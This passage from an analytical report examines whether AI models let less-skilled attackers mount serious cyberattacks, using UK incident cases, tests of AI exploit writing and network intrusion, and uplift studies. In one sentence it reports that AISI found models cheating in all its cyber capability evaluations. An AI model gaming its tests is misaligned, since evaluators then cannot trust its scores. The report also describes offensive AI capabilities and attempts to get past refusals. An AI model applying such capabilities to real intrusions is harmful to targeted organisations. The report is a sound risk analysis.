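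The NCSC's figures for serious incidents also point to capable attackers, but don't show how many were criminals. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that a substantial proportion of the incidents the agency handled in its 2025 reporting year involved either states or "highly capable criminal groups". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Horne said in a lecture that about 75 per cent of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 appeared to be linked to states. On that estimate, skilled criminals were behind at most about a quarter of them.

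### Marks & Spencer and the Co-op

In spring 2025, attackers hit the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. CPO Magazine describes the first two attacks as typical of the 18 incidents that the NCSC placed in its second-highest category, "highly significant", that year. None reached the highest. If the ministers were right that serious attacks depended on a few skilled criminals, one would expect veteran experts to be behind attacks like these.

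In July 2025 the NCA arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the three attacks. *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (Krebs on Security, 2025) linked the breaches to Scattered Spider, a loose group of English-speaking criminals who often impersonate employees or contractors to persuade IT help desks to let them in. Goldman, Bradley and colleagues (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack*, that investigators found the retail attackers had used phishing to gain access and then demanded ransoms. On these accounts, the attackers got in by deceiving people and did not need a zero-day.

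CPO Magazine attributes the same attacks to DragonForce ransomware. This and the reports about Scattered Spider could both be true, because one group may have broken in and used another's ransomware, which would fit the usual division of labour.

No one has yet proved who attacked the shops. The NCA did not confirm the suspects' names in 2025, but Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) reports that two of those arrested were Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair. A court has since jailed both men for other attacks. They admitted the 2024 hack of Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, and Flowers also admitted offences against two American healthcare companies.

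The TfL case is still useful because the guilty pleas settle who carried out the attack. Flowers was 18 and Jubair 20 when a judge sentenced each of them to five and a half years in July 2026, so both were teenagers at the time of the attack. They put 148 systems out of action and cost TfL £29 million, according to the National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London*. Flowers had recorded videos of Jubair moving through TfL's systems while the two exchanged messages. Kelly reports in *Duo accused of role in TfL cyber attack plead guilty* that Flowers had also visited an online platform that sold logins stolen in earlier breaches, but does not say that a bought login was used to get into TfL.

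The two men were young but not beginners, so their case doesn't prove that anyone could already carry out such an attack. American prosecutors allege that Jubair and other members of Scattered Spider carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025 and collected at least $115 million in ransoms. They also allege that he took part in a 2022 campaign of fraudulent text messages that led to break-ins at more than 130 organisations. Krebs on Security traces his activity back to the age of 15, when he was allegedly tricking technology companies into handing over customers' data. If the allegations are true, he had years of practice, much of it in deceiving people.

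The NCA said that its action against Flowers and Jubair had "effectively halted" Scattered Spider's criminal activity, and that Microsoft had confirmed the arrests badly damaged the group's ability to operate. This supports the ministers' argument, because if removing two people could stop what the NCA called the most significant cybercrime threat to the UK in recent years, that threat depended on very few criminals. There is reason for caution, however, because the NCA was describing its own success, and American courts were dealing with other members at about the same time, including Noah Urban, who received a ten-year sentence in August 2025. The NCA also called both men leading members, while the Crown Prosecution Service said only that they had at times claimed to belong to the group, according to The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026).

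### Jaguar Land Rover

Goldman and colleagues reported in June 2026 that, according to five people familiar with the case, a group of Russian hackers was responsible for the August 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover. Several of them said that Microsoft, which had been tracking the group, had identified it to Jaguar Land Rover within days. Many people had initially believed a claim of responsibility by Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a collective whose name combines those of known criminal groups, but investigators reportedly concluded otherwise.

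By this account, the Russian hackers got in through vulnerabilities in ageing technology and were inside the network by June 2025. That month a different hacker, who sold access to compromised systems, published details showing that someone had broken in. The company updated its software and rebuilt an old, critical server, but by then the Russian group had a foothold and was waiting. On 31 August it released ransomware designed to lock the main servers and the backups. Some of the experts who examined it had never seen its encryption method, and one called it "mind-blowing".

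Of the attacks in 2025, the one on Jaguar Land Rover best supports the premise that serious attacks depended on a few skilled criminals. The attackers were patient, knew the network well and could write or obtain ransomware that surprised specialists. But it is doubtful whether they were criminals in the ministers' sense. They told the company that they would be in touch within 72 hours, but they never demanded money. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that experts thought the novel ransomware, the strategic timing and the effort to hide who was responsible suggested Kremlin backing.

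Russia's role in the attack is not settled. The New York Times relied on anonymous sources, who said the authorities were still examining whether the Russian government had directed the attack or merely tolerated it. In October 2026 the British government had still not officially named anyone, according to UNN's *Russia suspected of large-scale cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). Al Carns, a former defence minister, had told a Chatham House event in July that the attack was state-sponsored, but said he was not relying on an official assessment by the Ministry of Defence. He reasoned that an attack on this scale could hardly have happened without the knowledge of the state the hackers worked from. But a state can know about an attack without sponsoring it, and the NCA has long said that Russia tolerates many of its cybercriminals.

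### Simple weaknesses and serious damage

The ministers' remark that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses fits their premise only if the most serious attacks are a different set. Measured by damage, they clearly are, because most of what companies count as attacks does little harm. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. The middle half of businesses gave figures between £0 and £200, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. By contrast, UNN cites an estimate that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. In the government survey, 38 per cent of businesses reported phishing and only 1 per cent reported ransomware, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks*.

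Measured by how the attackers get in, the difference mostly disappears. The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, as ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports:

- exploiting a vulnerability in an application that faces the internet, such as a website or customer portal
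- phishing
- misusing a genuine account, for example with a stolen password
- exploiting a service that lets staff connect from outside the office

State-backed attackers used similar openings. techUK, summarising the same review, noted that even state-linked intrusions often exploited vulnerabilities that victims had not patched in time. The 2025 attacks also fit this pattern, with phishing at the retailers and old technology at Jaguar Land Rover.

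The 88 per cent figure does not show that these attacks were easy. Attacks on internet-facing applications include those using flaws that the owner should have fixed two years ago and those using zero-days that nobody else knows about. Phishing ranges from a clumsy mass email to a well-rehearsed phone call. The figure also describes only how attacks began, and it covers incidents at large organisations generally, so the most damaging ones could be concentrated in the remaining 12 per cent.

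Whether an incident costs nothing or closes a factory depends largely on the work after the break-in, such as taking control unnoticed and making recovery difficult. Flowers's videos showed Jubair working his way through TfL's systems, and the Jaguar Land Rover attackers spent the summer inside the company's network. This expertise seems to have been scarce. The tasks the ministers listed mostly help with getting in, which criminals could already do with a bought password, a published exploit or a phone call.

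The ministers' premise is stronger for companies that do the basics well. The NCSC and NCA thought that measures such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login would interrupt most ransomware attacks. An attacker may need a zero-day to get into a company that has taken these measures, and the difficulty of finding one has given most gangs a good reason to try somewhere else. If AI makes zero-days easy to find, these companies lose that protection.

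## How AI finds software weaknesses and writes exploits

The ministers' second premise was that AI models were becoming able to do two of the experts' tasks, finding weaknesses in software and writing exploits for them. The evidence from 2026 supports both claims, though Mythos mainly changed exploit writing, because AI systems were already good at finding weaknesses. By December, models in tests could also take over most of a company's network after getting a foothold in it, an ability the ministers had not mentioned.

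### What an expert does

A vulnerability often starts with a programmer's assumption, for example that nobody would send the program a message above a certain length. An expert looking for one reads the code, especially the parts that handle data from strangers, and guesses what input the programmer did not foresee. The expert then runs the program with that input. Usually it does no harm, and the expert goes back to the code with a better idea of how it works.

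If the hypothesis is right, the program often just crashes. A crash can be a serious nuisance, but it doesn't give the attacker control. To get that, the expert has to work out what the program was doing when it failed, then shape the input so that the program keeps running and follows the attacker's instructions. Operating systems and web browsers have layers of defences against this, and a single flaw rarely gets past all of them, so experts link several flaws into a chain. One flaw might let an attacker read memory that should be off limits, while another lets them change it, and the attack may need both.

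These later steps probably took the scarcest skill. Developers long ago automated part of the search with fuzzers, which feed random data to software and watch for crashes, but fuzzers don't turn those crashes into exploits. Anthropic's technical account of Mythos, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026), reports that the model wrote exploits in hours that professional security testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their main concern was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for exploits and then combine those blocks into complete attacks.

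The search could still take an expert a long time. Fuzzers are poor at finding errors of logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, because these errors don't crash the program. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to uncover, according to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* (Witts, 2026).

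### How an AI agent repeats the work

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. Much as a human expert would, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. If the guess was wrong, it used what it had learned to make another. At the end, it either reported that it had found nothing or described the flaw, with a demonstration and instructions for reproducing it.

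The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then ran many copies of the model at once, each concentrating on a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. Finally, another copy read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

This works well because a computer can often check the answer. A standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it should not, so a wrong guess fails the check and wastes only computing time. Anthropic had earlier used this kind of check with Opus 4.6, an older model, and reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which were real.

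Intuition is valuable in a human expert partly because the expert has time for only a few attempts. An agent can make up for weaker intuition by trying far more often. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

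Logic errors are harder to check. A program that admits the wrong user triggers no error, so someone has to judge whether the designers intended that behavior. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos found many logic errors, but that they could not confirm them as reliably. A model may also pass an automatic check without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score means little unless the testers have looked at how the model got it.

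### What Mythos could exploit

Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

These exploits would not have worked by themselves against the browser people use. The target imitated one component of Firefox and left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page to a small part of the computer. The 181 successes therefore measure only one step of a full attack. The comparison between the models is still informative because both faced the same simplified target.

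Carlini and colleagues also tested the models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the software. They graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two grades, one in the third, and no complete takeovers. Mythos produced 595 in the lowest two grades and a handful in the third and fourth, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Ten is a small share of 7,000, but each takeover would previously have needed a specialist.

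For ordinary companies, flaws that the software's maker has already fixed may matter more than zero-days. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and asked which it might be able to exploit. It chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The model sometimes referred to instructions that other people had published, so not all of this work was original.

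Criminals may gain only modestly, since exploits for most patched flaws were already appearing on their forums within days. AI would make more difference for flaws that no skilled person had bothered to exploit.

Mythos also failed at some difficult tasks. In several thousand scans of Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could reach from another machine, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. Its successful Linux exploits gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the computer. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

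It did better with FreeBSD, another operating system. After several hours, with no human help beyond the first request, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of certain servers over the internet. Another company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. This is unusually direct evidence for the ministers' premise, because the newer model didn't need the expert that the older one had needed. However, the flaw was fairly easy to exploit because the usual defences didn't apply to that part of the code.

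Experts still contributed to some of the most damaging attacks in Anthropic's account. Mythos found flaws in several browsers and wrote the first exploits by itself, but researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. One resulting web page could give an attacker control of the core of a visitor's operating system.

### The engineers without security training

Carlini and colleagues also report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. By the next morning they had a complete, working exploit. This is relevant to whether the model supplies expertise or only saves experts time, since the engineers had little security expertise of their own.

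But this is an anecdote, and Carlini and colleagues do not report how many engineers tried or how often the model failed. The engineers were also far from typical beginners, since they worked for the company that built the model and could use it when hardly anyone outside could. Producing an exploit on a test machine also falls short of successfully attacking a company. The story is good evidence that a competent programmer no longer needs to be a security specialist to produce an exploit, but it is weak evidence about people who cannot program.

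Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account when it appeared, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed and the company withheld the details. For some of the flaws, it published digital fingerprints of its reports, which will let others confirm later that the documents existed in April. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, so reviews by people outside the company are particularly useful.

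### How much was new

The ministers mentioned finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits together, but the research organisation Epoch AI assessed them separately when it reviewed the public evidence in June. According to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits, but its practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities was unclear.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into an index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

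Some sceptics had argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some tests used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy to separate the two models. But a gap of a few months between models does not protect companies for long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for these skills. If so, other developers will probably produce models with similar skills even without trying to.

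In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record for 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic was offering partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to search their software. With that much more searching, the organisations would probably have found many more flaws even with older models.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did much better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers. Both assessments can be true, because even a model that good can find little in code that other AI tools have just searched.

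AI was finding flaws well before Mythos. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for automated systems that find and fix vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted, or 77 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the improvement in a single year was large.

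Epoch AI thinks Mythos's real advantage in finding software flaws may be in sorting them. It raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at identifying which flaws matter, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Experts used to spend a good deal of time on this sorting, so the improvement also reduces the need for them, though less visibly than a new exploit does.

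### From one machine to a whole network

An exploit may get an attacker into only one machine, and taking over the rest of the network seems to have been the harder part of past ransomware attacks. AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that its experts build.

The first of AISI's simulated attacks that a model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's experts had arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence, and the model began with access to the network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In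 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

These results were limited because someone had made sure that a way through existed, and a real network may not have one. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

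Zero Energy represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. The company has separate sections for general business, administration and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches individual machines for signs of attack. The models started with no login details, and their goal was administrative control of the research section's Windows machines. AISI told them only this goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

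| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small, with strong security controls |
| Way through | 32 steps arranged by AISI | None planted |
| First solved | April 2026, by Mythos | December 2026, by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Success rate | Mythos: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |
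| Median cost of a run | – | GPT-6 Astra: $429; GPT-6.2 Astra: $168 |
| Median time | – | GPT-6 Astra: 42.6 hours; GPT-6.2 Astra: 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost roughly $11 an hour, far less than a company would pay a security specialist. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

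In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI had still predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, so it was surprised when the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

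How the models solved the range is as relevant to the ministers' premise as their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. Experts use the same cycle to find flaws in a single program, but the models applied it to a whole network. AISI had not seen a model do original security research of this kind on its earlier ranges.

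The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded every time in a set of exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 85 per cent. But it barely improved at avoiding detection, scoring 52 per cent against the older model's 51 per cent. The criminals and states behind the worst attacks have often needed to stay hidden for weeks. GPT-6 Astra also did not manage a successful attack on a fully hardened target.

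### What AISI's tests leave out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated software monitored the machines, but there were no human security staff, or AI standing in for them, to follow up an alert, disconnect a computer or change a password. Ciaran Martin's objection to the Mythos tests, that the model had yet to face a goalkeeper, therefore applies here too.

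A router configuration error also made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from the internet. A criminal could sometimes skip that stage by paying an access broker, but this would probably cost much more than the AI.

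Some other simplifications could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which have helped real attackers. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

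Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves. But he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

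The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger computing budget, better tools around the model or a person steering it could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which could depend heavily on the attacker's skill. An expert might notice when the model was wasting time and redirect it, while a beginner would have to rely on the model's judgement. The beginner would also first have to set up the agent and find a way into a real company, steps that AISI's specialists handled in the test.

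## How much AI helps unskilled attackers compared with skilled ones

In experiments in 2025, AI chatbots seemed to help beginner hackers more than they helped people with technical training, but even then few beginners could complete a difficult attack. By April 2026, AI agents could complete the same attacks with almost no guidance. Criminals were slower to benefit. On open forums in the first half of 2026, beginners still complained that they got little out of AI, while people who could already program found it useful.

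### What the user still has to do

AISI's network tests show what a model can do once specialists have set it up and given it a target. Someone attacking a real company has to choose a task the model can manage, give it the relevant facts, spot wrong answers and know how to use the correct ones. A person who can't do all of this may get very little from even an excellent model.

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving AI to a random half of a group of similar people and seeing how much better that half does. A model that does very well in tests may still provide little uplift, because its users cannot direct it or could do the task without it.

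Whether beginners or experts appear to gain more from AI can also depend on how uplift is measured. If AI raises a beginner's success rate from 2 to 10 per cent and an expert's from 60 to 80 per cent, the expert gains more percentage points, 20 against 8. But the beginner's success rate grows fivefold, while the expert's grows by a third. People who say that novices gain most from AI often don't specify which measure they mean.

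AI may also be good at a task that was not holding criminals back. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives phishing as an example. ChatGPT could write fluent scam emails from late 2022, but the FBI's complaints centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden fall that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. If scammers were short of domains rather than good prose, ChatGPT would have helped them little.

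### Experiments with chatbots

In 2024, researchers at Meta tested how much AI helped people with hacking challenges, but models have improved so much since then that the results are now mainly of historical interest. The best controlled evidence comes from a trial that AISI commissioned and the research organisation RAND ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a series of challenges, including three complete attacks of varying difficulty. Half could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

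On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. But the researchers could easily have missed a real effect, because dividing 157 people by both skill and access to AI left fairly small groups.

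Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them with every task. That early help would matter for the ministers' argument even if few novices finished, because people who get past the first obstacle are more likely to carry on and learn.

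AI also seemed to speed up novices more than technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though this difference was not significant either. The models' safeguards probably reduced how much AI helped. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times.

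*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the contestants in a university capture-the-flag contest, in which teams solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. They had 24 hours and an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Because all of them could use AI, the study cannot measure how much it helped them, but it does show how people of different skill used the same models and what went wrong for beginners.

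Before the contest, most participants said they wanted to understand the model's code and commands before running them, but even many skilled participants ran whatever it suggested. They typically came back with the result within 23 seconds, and they reviewed and then rejected a suggestion less than 1 per cent of the time. The puzzles' author read some of the conversations and thought these users were only passing messages between the AI and the computer.

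The skilled users gave the model information it did not have. One high-scoring team, for instance, told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Teams with less knowledge often pasted in the whole puzzle and asked for a solution, and if that failed, some simply asked again. These repeated requests succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Inexperienced AI users succeeded at 27 per cent of all the tasks they attempted, and experienced AI users at 62 per cent.

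Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Of the participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64 per cent earned intermediate or high scores, whereas 85 per cent of those with neither solved at most one puzzle. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, and anyone who had solved more than five had probably learned something about security too.

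Some complete beginners did better by asking the model to explain things. One participant with no security experience used its answers to work out what to try next and solved several puzzles. The participant said afterwards that the hardest part had been not knowing what to ask.

Two smaller studies also suggest that AI helps beginners, but they provide little evidence about criminals. Participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) got better at spotting intrusions, a defender's task, when they worked with a language model. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) followed only one person, a skilled IT professional who was new to hacking contests.

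### Experts gain speed

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a much larger contest, with 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Among the top 5 per cent of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

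The figures don't show how much AI helped a team of a given skill, so we can't conclude from them that AI helps weak teams most. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those that entered with it may have been more committed or more skilled to begin with. The company also ranked the teams by their results in the same contest, so any mediocre team that AI lifted into the top 5 per cent counted as elite.

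Speed showed the reverse pattern. In the top 5 per cent, AI teams completed challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams. Lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*). The company's briefing says AI teams were 43 per cent faster on average, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower.

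The strongest teams were also quick to adopt agents. In a 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one account for an AI agent, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents improved the teams' results. It also concludes that organisations should invest in skilled people. Hack The Box sells training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the speed figures also support it.

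An extortion gang that can already break into most of its chosen victims has little room to raise its success rate, so AI would help it mainly by making its attacks faster.

### When an agent does the work

The RAND trial was soon out of date. After it ended, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process froze. In the original trial, almost nobody had completed the harder attacks, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work.

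Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is probably right for the test attacks, because the agent left so little for a person to do. The finding is stronger evidence for the ministers' argument than anything in the original trial, because the models were on public sale and people with technical training had failed at the work.

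But researchers ran the agent in the retest, so it didn't measure how much AI helps novices. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and no one was defending the systems. In one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need active defenders.

Tang and colleagues found something similar when they ran agents on their own on the university contest's puzzles, using the same Claude models as the participants. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours at a cost of less than $100. Inexperienced users had therefore been getting less out of the models than the models could achieve unaided. But replacing the user with an agent did not help much when the model was weak. The same agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 with a smaller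 model.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

People in a study may behave differently from criminals, who choose their own tasks and have real victims. Anthropic published the largest set of figures on actual misuse in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper rated 33 per cent of the accounts in the first half of that period as medium risk or higher, and 56 per cent in the second half.

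Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify what the users had done, so they are not a representative sample of the accounts Anthropic banned, or of criminals in general. The sample also leaves out anyone who escaped detection or used only other companies' models. Skilled attackers may be more likely to do either, in which case the study would understate how much they use AI.

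The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three elements:

- the user's threat profile, which includes technical skill
- how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted
- the impact, whether observed or only potential

Traditional risk formulas multiply their elements, so if one is zero the whole risk is zero. Guru and colleagues added theirs instead because they wanted to notice dangerous cases early. If someone uses Claude to write working malware but never deploys it, multiplying would give a score of zero, but adding can still give a high one. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate. But as Guru and colleagues state, the score therefore does not measure successful attacks.

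The score also does not measure uplift. It includes an estimate of what the model contributed, but Anthropic could not observe what the same people would have managed without the model. A skilled criminal who saved an hour and a beginner who did something previously impossible for them could both receive a high score.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33 to 56 per cent. They also report that more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live operations, which would support the ministers' argument. But the overall pattern of use changed little. The median user applied the model to 16 different attack techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

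Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid partly comparing skill with itself. The correlation between skill and what remained was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore accounted for roughly 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other elements. The number of techniques also differed little between the groups. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*.

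One explanation is that AI let unskilled people attempt much the same things as skilled ones. Another is that the selection of accounts hid the difference. Anthropic had no reason to ban beginners who asked for nothing dangerous, and it may have missed the most careful experts. Leaving out people at both ends of a range usually weakens a correlation. Even if the figure is right for criminals in general, it describes what they tried to do with AI and how much harm that might have caused, so it cannot show that beginners succeeded as often as experts.

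Most of the 832 banned users wanted help with preparation. Guru and colleagues found that 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 users, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Their low number matters because moving through a network seems to have been one of the scarce skills in earlier attacks on large companies.

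### Whether novices can spot a model's mistakes

The CSIS commentary on Mythos argues instead that mid-level groups gain most from AI, because they know enough to check what a model produces but lack the staff and money to work as fast as the best attackers. Leading states can already do most of what AI offers them. Beginners often can't spot the mistakes in the code AI gives them.

CSIS relies here on a judgement by the security company CrowdStrike, which considers moderately resourced groups "highly likely to benefit the most". Neither measures how much such groups have gained. The best evidence concerns the other half of the argument. Two kinds of ransomware had the same faults in their encryption, which CSIS traces to templates from the same AI tool. Their makers had apparently released the code without noticing the faults.

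This can be true even though novices seemed to gain more than technical participants in the RAND trial. The trial compared beginners with people who were only slightly more skilled, and few participants could complete the harder attacks. It did not include established ransomware gangs, the kind of group CSIS has in mind.

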